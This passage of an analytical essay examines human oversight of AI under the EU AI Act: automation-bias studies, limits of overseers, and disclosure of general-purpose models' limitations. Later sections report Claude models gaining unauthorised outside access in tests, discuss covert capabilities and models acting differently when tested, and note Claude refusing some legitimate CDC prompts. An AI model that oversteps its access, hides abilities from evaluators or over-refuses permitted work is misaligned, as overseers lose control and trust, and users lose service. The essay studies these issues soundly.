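Telling people how reliable a system is changes how much they rely on it, but often only slightly. When Horowitz and Kahn described the AI as extensively tested instead of still undergoing testing, participants' switching rose by less than two percentage points. Ming Yin and colleagues (2019) gave participants accuracy figures and found that a higher figure increased trust, though the effect shrank once people had seen the program at work. An overseer like the supermarket recruiter also can't use an overall figure to work out which outputs to check. In a study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020),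 participants instead saw the program's confidence in each prediction. They relied on it more when its confidence was high, as one would want, but their decisions did not become more accurate. This may be partly because the same cases tend to be difficult for both people and programs.

Explanations of individual outputs help overseers less than their prominence in the law suggests. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see exactly how the model calculated its price were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes than those who saw only the result, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

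Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A sound program raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with an explanation. A deliberately biased program lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with an explanation. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the program, and some of these were plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis. Yet explaining the biased program's output improved accuracy by only about two points, too little to distinguish from chance, so most clinicians apparently did not notice the highlighted areas or did not know what to make of them.

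Language models easily produce fluent explanations, which increases the risk that people will accept wrong answers. In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources probably help because they let people check the answer against something other than the model.

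Training people on a program's known failures looks most promising, though the gains are small. Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of the kinds of cases a program handled badly. These descriptions could improve accuracy in tests with 225 participants on fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds, because people spotted more of the program's failures and relied on it more where it was strong. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues (2023) automated the approach. Their software finds groups of cases in which people trust a program too much or too little, describes each group in words, and lets people practise on examples with feedback. This made people about 5 per cent more accurate at finding traffic lights in blurred images, but did not help them answer exam-style questions with a language model. Telling people when to trust the program, without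 practice, made their results worse.

That last finding matters for Article 13, which lets a provider hand over a list of limitations without anyone practising on them. It also agrees with Hawley's advice to train Patriot crews on difficult cases until they learn from experience when to trust the system. A crew that has only read about false alarms may not recognise one within a minute.

The design of the job can undo the benefits of training. In a 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 participants to review an AI's suggestions. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. A recruiter who must justify each override in writing, but not each agreement, has the same incentive to accept the AI's suggestions.

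All of these experiments are limited to tasks where the researchers knew the right answer. An aircraft is friendly or hostile, and a mammogram can be compared with a biopsy. Whether a recruiter should have shortlisted an applicant is partly a matter of judgement, so researchers cannot count her errors in the same way. Langer and colleagues add that the skills differ, since someone supervising a self-driving car needs sustained vigilance, while someone overseeing hiring or credit may need training in moral reasoning. Results from one setting may therefore not hold in the other.

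Most of the tasks were also short, with the West Point survey taking a median of 12 minutes. Real overseers work with the same system for months. In that time they could learn its weaknesses or stop paying attention, and a 12-minute survey can't show which. Errors are also much more common in experiments than in real work. Participants who receive wrong advice in half the cases are more likely to stay alert than a loan officer who sees one mistake a week. But the officer can phone the applicant or ask a colleague, while participants usually have only what is on the screen.

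### Ben Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and uses this kind of evidence to argue that people cannot do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and rarely improve the outcome. Green also argues that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that could not otherwise defend a biased risk score can do so by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who serves as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green would instead have institutions justify the use of an algorithm, and show that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

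The dispute over Lavender illustrates Green's concern, whichever account is true. The Israeli military answers criticism of the program largely by pointing to the analyst and the commander. That is a good answer if they examine the evidence as the military's procedures require, but if they spend 20 seconds on each name, it makes a nearly automatic process look like a human decision.

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence comes mostly from badly designed oversight. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only if she has enough power over the system, adequate access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. In most of the failures above, the overseers lacked at least one of these. The people who attacked the Tornado lacked facts, and some of the Joint Research Centre's bankers had other priorities. This is a fair reply to the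 claim that people *cannot* oversee algorithms, since the training experiments show that they can get somewhat better at it. But it does not remove the worry about legitimacy, because a policy that merely requires a human overseer also permits badly designed oversight. Article 14 is better because it requires oversight to be effective, but it sets no measurable standard.

Another reply is that removing the overseer and keeping the algorithm may be worse, because nobody could then stop the algorithm when it fails in a way its testers never imagined. Averages like Vaccaro and colleagues' hardly capture such failures, because the failures are rare and the experiments mostly cover routine cases. Green could answer that human oversight leads agencies to keep flawed algorithms, and that he does not propose keeping them without it. Experiments on how well people identify aircraft or read mammograms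 cannot settle whether oversight has this effect, because that depends on how officials and courts behave.

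## Does a system's superior skill make the duty impossible?

Green's evidence concerns overseers who do the job badly. A more radical objection is that once a system surpasses the people in charge of it, nobody can do the job, however careful or well trained they are. The lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło writes in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* that critics of AI regulation regularly raise this objection. It can be set out as an argument with four premises:

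1. The duty requires a person to have a certain understanding of the system.
2. Nobody can have that understanding of a system that surpasses them at its task.
3. Nothing else may stand in for the person's understanding.
4. A system that fails the duty may not lawfully be used.

If all four are true, every system that surpasses its overseers is unlawful. A government that wants to keep the best systems would then have to accept approval from people who do not understand them, and the duty would become a formality. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes the likely result, a human in the loop who rubber-stamps the system's output and so provides no meaningful oversight.

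Wojdyło replies that even where systems exceed human abilities, only humans can understand the broader context in which they operate and identify the risks. That is plausible for a program that scores loan applications from a dozen numbers. But it is a claim about what systems can do at present, and a program that also reads the applicant's letters and the local news may know more about the context than the loan officer does. A better reply has to look at what the rules require people to understand. (Whether institutions, tools or limits on use could replace a person's understanding, which premise 3 denies, is a separate question.)

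### Skill and comprehensibility

Premise 2 wrongly assumes that a system's skill determines how well people can understand it. A pocket calculator is far better than its owner at long division but is easy to understand, while a badly trained image classifier can be both incompetent and hard to understand.

Chess engines are far stronger than any human and hard to follow. A club player may have no idea why an engine gave up a bishop, but she can still know how strong the engine is, because chess ratings are calculated from results. An engine rated 700 points above its opponent should score about 98 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. She can also know some of its weaknesses, such as *fortresses*, positions in which the side with fewer pieces has arranged them so that the opponent can never break through. Engines have often evaluated fortresses as winning for the side with more pieces,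 because they count the extra pieces and cannot search far enough ahead to find that no breakthrough is possible. A player who knows this will be suspicious when the engine reports the same large advantage for thirty moves. She has system understanding, even though the engine would beat her in every game.

She cannot predict the engine's moves, though. If she could, she could play them herself and would be just as strong. Superior skill therefore does prevent the overseer from predicting the system's particular choices, but she can still predict that she will lose.

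Knowing that a program will win is enough in chess, but not in war. A commander who uses a planning program also needs to estimate how many civilians will die in the course of winning the battle, because he cannot judge proportionality without that estimate.

In mathematics, people can be sure that a particular result is correct without following the reasoning behind it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published independent AI-written proofs of a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP (miho, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains it through two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Determinants are quick to compute even for large tables. The conjecture is that permanents of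 large tables cannot be computed quickly using only addition and multiplication.

Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that no mathematician had gone through the proof when Anthropic posted it. But Lean's check does not depend on whether anyone can follow the argument, so a person can rely on it without having read the proof.

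Someone has to compile the code and check that it states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The Lean statement is about natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

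A mathematician who relies on Lean therefore needs to know what the checked statement means (output understanding), but she does not need reason understanding. Output understanding can still take a lot of work. AI has also produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

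### Plans that nobody can check

Unlike chess and Lean, many important tasks have nothing besides the overseer's own judgement to settle whether the system was right.

Suppose a program advises an army to cross a river at one ford rather than another. The army can carry out only one plan, so nobody learns how the other would have gone. If the crossing fails, the program's plan may still have had the better odds. Officers can test the plans in a simulation, but the simulated enemy does only what its designers thought of.

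A long-range policy is even harder to check. If a program recommends where to build reservoirs for the next fifty years, the results will arrive long after the program is obsolete. People may also disagree about whether the policy succeeded, because they weigh the needs of farmers and fish differently.

Medical strategies fall in between. A program might recommend treating a patient's kidney disease before her heart disease. She can only have one sequence of treatments, so her doctor cannot find out whether the other would have been better for her. But a health service can compare thousands of patients. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same program, DocBot, to draw up treatment plans. One fully automates the plans, while doctors at the other review them and may adapt them. If researchers assigned patients to the two hospitals at random, they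 could measure how good DocBot is and whether the doctors' review improves on it.

A doctor could not learn from the trial whether the plan in front of her is good. According to *Beyond Automation*, a clinician needs enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge a system's output if she is to supervise it meaningfully. A good doctor could have all of these and still be unable to tell whether an unusual plan is a mistake or reflects an insight she lacks.

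Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim, but it is plausible for systems that outperform people on tasks where nobody can score the answers. Even then, the overseer can catch some mistakes. An officer may know that the ford flooded last night, and a doctor may know that her patient is allergic to one of the drugs. But catching these factual errors does not show whether the rest of the plan is wise.

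### What a known weakness is worth

An overseer who is worse than the system at its task can still improve the results, but only if she knows where it fails. Suppose a program and a radiologist each decide whether 1,000 scans show a tumour. The program gets 20 wrong and she gets 100 wrong, and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 2 scans. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 116 scans. The program is wrong on 18 of these and she is wrong on the other 98.

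She is right in only 18 of those 116 disagreements, or fewer than one in six. If she overrides the program every time they disagree, her answers replace the program's and the number of errors rises from 20 to 100. More generally, if the program's error rate is *s* and hers is *h*, the chance that she is right when they disagree is

*s*(1 − *h*) / [*s*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *s*)].

This is more than half only if *s* is greater than *h*. A radiologist who knows only the two error rates should therefore never override the program. This seems to support the critics, because the better she understands how good the program is, the less reason she has to intervene.

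But suppose she knows that the program's 20 errors are all among 50 scans from an old machine, so it is wrong on 40 per cent of those scans. If she decides only those 50 and is still right 90 per cent of the time, she will make about 5 errors, and the program will make none on the other 950.

| What the radiologist does | Expected errors in 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| Leaves every scan to the program | 20 |
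| Overrides whenever she disagrees | 100 |
| Decides 50 scans picked at random | 24 |
| Decides the 50 scans from the old machine | 5 |

She makes five times as many errors as the program overall, but she and the program together make a quarter as many as the program alone. This is a good reason for Article 14 to refer to a system's "capacities and limitations". If she understands both, she can tell which 50 scans to read herself and leave the other 950 to the program. She does not have to match the program's skill or follow its reasoning to do this.

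The description of the limitation has to let her recognise the affected scans before she knows the right answer. "Scans that the program misreads" covers every error but doesn't help her do this. She also has to read those scans better than the program does. If the old machine's blurred images confuse her too, and she gets more than 20 of the 50 wrong, she should leave them to the program as well.

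Griesel and Matschak report that the European Parliament's rejected exception to the stop-button requirement would also have covered human interference that would "negatively impact the performance". They question whether humans are superior when decisions demand great precision or must be made under time pressure. But the loss of the exception does less harm than they suggest. Article 14 requires that the radiologist be able to override the program, but it does not require her to do so on the 950 scans where the program is better.

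### When nobody knows where the errors are

We can't safely assume that anyone knows about the old machine. If nobody has noticed the problem, the radiologist's best policy is to leave all 1,000 scans to the program and accept 20 errors.

If biopsies later show which patients had tumours, an analyst can discover the problem by listing the program's mistakes and seeing what they have in common. Without biopsies, the analyst can find a clue by sorting the radiologist's disagreements with the program by machine. She disagrees with it on 21 of the 50 scans from the old machine, or 42 per cent (18 where only the program is wrong and 3 where only she is). On the other 950 scans she disagrees 95 times, or 10 per cent.

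He still could not tell whether the radiologist or the program was at fault. He would see the same figures if the radiologist had misread 42 per cent of the old scans and the program had misread none. He would need other evidence to settle this, such as a few biopsies or a more skilled radiologist's reading. Such evidence may not exist for the river crossing or the reservoirs.

The errors may also have no pattern, in which case nobody can describe a limitation that would help. Developers usually try to fix the weaknesses they find, so the errors left in a good system are more likely to be ones that nobody has described. But some known limitations remain because retraining cannot remove them. For example, a program cannot take account of a patient's earlier illnesses if the hospital never recorded them.

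A weakness can stay hidden for years even in a system that people test constantly. The Go program KataGo was already much stronger than any human when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to attack it. The attacks revealed that KataGo could fail to defend a large ring of its stones when an opponent surrounded it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. This both supports and undermines premise 2, because a much weaker player could understand and use the weakness, but nobody could have listed it in the instructions before the attack. It is even harder to say whether anyone can state the limitations of today's general-purpose models.

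### Four kinds of understanding, four results

Premise 1 refers to "a certain understanding", and the argument succeeds or fails depending on which kind the rule requires.

| The person must understand | Main rules that require it | Can a less skilled person understand it? | Does the argument succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Article 14; the Pentagon's directive | Yes, if testers can score the system and its errors fall into recognisable classes | Not for such systems |
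| The output | Article 14 | Usually, but perhaps not a very long plan | Not for scores or theorems; possibly for plans |
| The effects | The law of war | Yes, if limits on the system or its surroundings make the effects predictable | Yes, for open-ended uses |
| The reasons | The EU's airline passenger rules, and few others | Often not | Yes, but only under these few rules |

The argument can succeed for effects in war without leading to an absurd result. If a commander cannot foresee what a brilliant program will do with his munitions, he cannot judge whether the attack is proportionate, and it is reasonable to call the attack unlawful. The same would be true if he gave the munitions to a brilliant but unpredictable officer. But superior skill could also make an attack's effects easier to foresee, if the program forecasts civilian harm better than the commander's staff does and someone has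 checked its past forecasts against what happened.

A court has already accepted something close to this argument with respect to reasons. In the airline passenger case, the CJEU responded to the opacity of AI by barring self-learning systems, and it kept the officials' duty to review matches. But the Court was concerned about opacity, not skill, and an opaque program that was worse than the officials would have caused the same problem.

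Article 14's weak wording does not help a provider whose system nobody can understand. The article requires only that overseers "are enabled" to understand the system, but nobody can be enabled to do the impossible. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the article also does not require a human to be present, only that a human be able to override the system. But an overseer who has a stop button and doesn't know when to press it is in much the same position as the man at the fire button.

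Another possible reply is that human oversight serves a purpose that does not depend on the system's skill. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) describes the work of the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who counts comprehension as one of three markers of effective oversight, alongside the overseer's authority and working environment. Fink argues that oversight works best when people are given a task they do well. They are not great at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, she says, but they can give the people affected an "ear". A loan officer who listens to a rejected applicant has to understand her circumstances, which he can do even if the program predicts defaults much better than he does. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks.

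### Whether an impossible duty lapses or bars the product

If a provider cannot make its recruitment program understandable in the way Article 14 requires, the law could either excuse the provider from that part of the duty or keep the program off the market. Premise 4 assumes the latter.

The case for excusing the provider begins with a principle of Roman law, that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. The Act gives this argument some support. Overseers must be able to understand the system only "as appropriate and proportionate", and providers must build oversight measures into it only "when technically feasible". Lawmakers also dropped the demand that overseers "fully" understand a system, which suggests they did not mean to require the impossible. A ban could also defeat the purpose of oversight. If the new insulin program that nobody understands harms 5 patients where the old one harms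 100, banning it to protect patients' health would leave more of them harmed.

The critics whom Wojdyło mentions object to having the rule on the ground that it is impossible to follow, but they do not claim that a provider may ignore it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes a milder view. It discusses several engineering problems that make compliance difficult for AI agents, and says that a provider need not have solved them before it sells the system. The provider must have identified the problems, documented how it reduces them, and set up monitoring that detects when these measures are not enough. On this view the duty still applies, but a provider can meet it without perfect understanding.

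The argument for barring the product is that Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, and to do so before the systems go on the market. Nobody is obliged to sell a recruitment program, so a provider can always comply by not selling it. The Roman principle protects only people who have no way to comply, so it does not excuse the provider, just as it would not excuse a carmaker that designed a car too fast for any brakes.

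Nannini and colleagues also give the clearest defence of this reading. They hold that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently be placed on the EU market. An agent drifts if, for instance, it finds uses for its tools that the provider did not foresee, or if its accumulated memory gradually changes what it does. A provider that cannot detect this drift cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when it was assessed, and so cannot show that people can oversee it.

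That conclusion is consistent with their milder remarks, because a provider need not have eliminated drift but must be able to notice it. Their argument also does not apply to a system merely because it is skilful. They point out that an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow *kⁿ* different paths, which for ten tools and eight steps is 100 million. Nobody can test them all, but a chess engine's user can know how strong it is and where it tends to go wrong without examining every possible game.

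Wojdyło comes close to the stricter reading. He argues in *In Principle* that providers should adapt their systems to the Act, even if this makes some systems less efficient, rather than regulators relaxing the Act to suit the systems. Where an output cannot be undone, he would have a person examine each case before it takes effect, rather than read the Act as banning all such systems. In his example, a program monitors several thousand students during an exam and can expel a student for cheating, but a person must first look at what the program noticed. That works because the reviewer can judge the student's behaviour for herself. He concedes that such review may be very difficult for systems that run critical infrastructure. It would be no easier for a plan that nobody is able to judge.

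Others see the difficulty but draw neither conclusion. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that Article 14 naively assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. An emergency stop, for example, works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it. They treat this as a flaw that policymakers should correct. Baum and colleagues also think that overseers can do only so much by reacting to what an agent does, but they hold that the provider must still make effective oversight possible by designing the agent so that people can set its limits and purposes in advance.

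Premise 4 also says that nobody may *use* a system that fails the duty, but the law is less clear about use than about sale. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires the provider to specify oversight measures but does not oblige the deployer to carry them out. Wojdyło calls this omission an essential defect, but he infers the obligation from the rule that deployers must follow the provider's instructions. His reading is better because those instructions must describe the oversight measures. If he is wrong, oversight could become a formality even for systems that everyone understands.

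On balance, the stricter reading fits Article 14 better, and it gives providers a reason to look for their programs' weaknesses. If impossibility excused them, a provider that had never looked could more easily claim that nobody was able to understand those weaknesses. Under the stricter reading, it has to find out enough to tell the overseer which cases to check. This need not keep a highly skilled program off the market, because Article 14 requires only the relevant limitations, not an explanation of every result. A provider that still cannot describe those limitations may have to restrict the program to uses it has tested. The drawback is that in a case like the insulin program, patients would be worse off while the provider searched for the failures.

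Nannini and colleagues expect providers to assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, with outside assessment only for biometric ones. The provider would therefore usually decide whether anyone can properly understand its system, and a company that has spent years on its recruitment program is unlikely to conclude that nobody can. A national authority can later order the company to withdraw a program that breaks the rules and endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but it would first have to establish what the overseers had failed to understand.

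## Can anyone state the capacities and limitations of a general-purpose system?

The supermarket recruiter could find the wrongly rejected applicants because a software firm had tested its program on people with career breaks and told her the result. Suppose the chain instead gives the CVs to a *general-purpose model*, which its developer trained to handle almost any request in words, pictures or code. The same model also drafts contracts and plans holidays. Many companies run such models as *agents*, which use tools such as a browser or a mailbox to carry out tasks with many steps. Someone still has to tell the recruiter where the model goes wrong, but even its developer may not know.

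### Why a classifier's limits fit in a table

A firm that sells a narrow scoring program can list its limits because the program always does the same task, which is scoring CVs. The firm collects old CVs, compares the program's scores with what happened, and works out an error rate for each group of applicants. It can also calculate how many CVs it needs. If the program makes no mistakes on 300 CVs from one group, its true error rate for that group is probably below 1 per cent, because a program with a 1 per cent error rate would make no mistakes on 300 CVs only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testing ten groups this way would take 3,000 CVs.

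An office assistant might handle 50 kinds of task, with ten common ways of wording a request and six combinations of tools. That makes 3,000 situations, and getting the same assurance about each would take 900,000 tests. Users will also invent tasks that nobody listed, and for some, such as advice on reorganising a department, nobody can mark the answers. Developers therefore test a sample of tasks and assume that the system will perform similarly on similar ones.

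How well a person does some tasks is usually a good guide to how well they will do similar ones, but models' abilities are less even. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. Using GPT-4 improved their work on most tasks. But on one task, which the researchers had chosen because it was just beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The task looked no harder than the others. Today's models could probably do it, so a list of limitations that included it would now be wrong.

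Results also depend on the model's tools and on its *prompt*, the instructions it receives. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only the formatting of a prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation, could shift one small model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but the effect of tools is harder to dismiss. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in the same year that many additions to a finished model, such as tools and better prompting, raised its test scores as much as training it with more than five times the computing power. A developer who tests the model without these additions may therefore understate what a customer's version can do.

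### How often models guess

Outsiders regularly measure one limitation, the tendency to make things up. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, set 6,000 questions on 42 topics and scored them so that a wrong answer costs more than an admission of ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and gives the share on which the model guessed. In October and November 2026 the rates for leading models were far apart:

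| Model | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The difference matters to anyone who relies on the answers. Suppose two models each answer 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the first answers 59 per cent of the rest wrongly and declines the others, about 207 of its answers are wrong, or nearly one in four. If the second answers only 4 per cent of the rest wrongly, 14 of its answers are wrong, or about one in fifty.

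These figures can help a buyer choose a model, but they are much less useful to an overseer. They don't show which answers are guesses, and they come from factual questions. A model that rarely invents a date might still credit an applicant with a diploma she doesn't have. A model can also have a low rate without being able to answer many questions correctly. In September, according to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on the firm's list was 1 per cent, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question it would otherwise have got wrong.

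The figures also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had brought the rate down from 92 to 51 per cent at maximum effort. By November the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 per cent. A deployer that copied the September figure into its instructions would have had to correct it within about two months.

### What Anthropic and its reviewers could establish

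Developers know more about their models than a quiz can show. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to establish what a company's models cannot do. In part of it, Anthropic argues that there is a low risk from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first step in the argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. The first limitation listed in the report is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and the list adds that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

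METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

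Their agreement depends on knowing what the models cannot do, which is the hardest thing to establish with a test. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been given a poor prompt or the wrong tools. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it, because the score can't show how much further their abilities go. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate research.

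METR has also found that conclusion hard to check. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was low. For the August report, Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, the models crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set itself, and Anthropic did not conclude that they had.

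Developers can also miss what a model has already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, because a mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three. Staff found the fourth only in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts for METR. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic did eventually find the problem in its records, but few deployers could search on that scale.

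A developer may still be able to write instructions for a recruiter, because it can know that its model misreads foreign diplomas even if it is unsure whether the model could sabotage a laboratory. The October review's finding about withheld evidence is more directly relevant to disclosure. Examples missing from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer with only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. The review was light and based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing from it.

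### A general model that screens job applicants

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If the supermarket chain sets up an office chatbot to rank applicants, it must therefore write the instructions its own recruiter will read, even though it has never trained a model and may employ nobody who has.

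The chain can ask the developer for help. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, although free open-source models are mostly exempt. The minimum contents, set out in an annex, include the model's intended tasks, size and training data, but not error rates, let alone those for applicants with career breaks. The omission is unsurprising because the developer cannot foresee every use, but it leaves the chain without the information it is supposed to pass on under Article 13.

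Article 25 also normally obliges the original provider of a finished chatbot to share information with the company that takes over its duties. The provider can easily avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, and one sentence in the terms of use would be enough. That sentence limits how the chatbot may be used and protects applicants if customers obey it, but it doesn't describe what the chatbot gets wrong.

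Suppose the chain does its own tests and writes good instructions, and the developer then replaces the model. A change that nobody planned for in the original assessment counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the Act, and the system then needs a new assessment. But the chain can't tell whether the change affects compliance until it repeats its tests. The chain would be wise to insist on a fixed version of the model, or at least on notice before the developer replaces it.

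Agents make the instructions even harder to write. If the chain lets the model look up applicants online and write to them, the recruiter needs to know what the model might do as well as how often it misjudges a CV. The agent may also drift, for example by starting to treat an applicant's old social media posts as evidence of reliability. This would be a limitation that nobody had tested for, and on Nannini and colleagues' reading, the chain, as the provider, must be able to detect it.

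It may not even be clear that the agent is doing recruitment. A manager might tell a general office agent to "deal with my inbox", which contains forty job applications, and the agent might reply to the ten it rates highest. Nobody set it up to select staff, so it has no instructions for doing so. The Act's duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which suits a scoring program much better than an agent that works out for itself what a request involves. The sensible course is for those in the chain to decide in advance whether the agent may handle applications at all, and to set its instructions and permissions to match.

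### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic told the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, that its model Claude was unfit for a particular use, and the department stopped doing business with the company. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

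Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department in January that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires users to gain a similar understanding of their systems. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

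The department's main answer was about who decides how it uses AI. Its AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) had made "any lawful use" a standard term of AI contracts. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He later accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose.

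After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. An internal memo called the model a "black box" whose behaviour Anthropic might alter in the middle of an operation. In August the district court struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

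These rulings concern the department's powers and motives, so they do not settle whether Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon. Amodei's public statement gives no error rates either. It resembles the instruction not to use a recruitment program for warehouse jobs: it tells the customer when to leave the system off, but a commander who wanted to use it anyway would learn nothing about which vehicles it confuses. (Amodei's emails to the department explained more.)

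Anthropic also combined a claim about Claude's limitations, that it is not reliable enough for this use, with a contract term forbidding the use. A customer can test the claim, and the department could have accepted it as a warning while still objecting to the term. Anthropic had a practical reason for wanting both. It cannot see how the department uses its models or switch them off once the department has them, so it could not step in if the department ignored a warning.

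The department also had a practical concern. The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Nobody disputed in the district court record that Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model, but a model can also refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped resolve the problem. Refusals are also a limitation that a commander needs to know about. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more broadly that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

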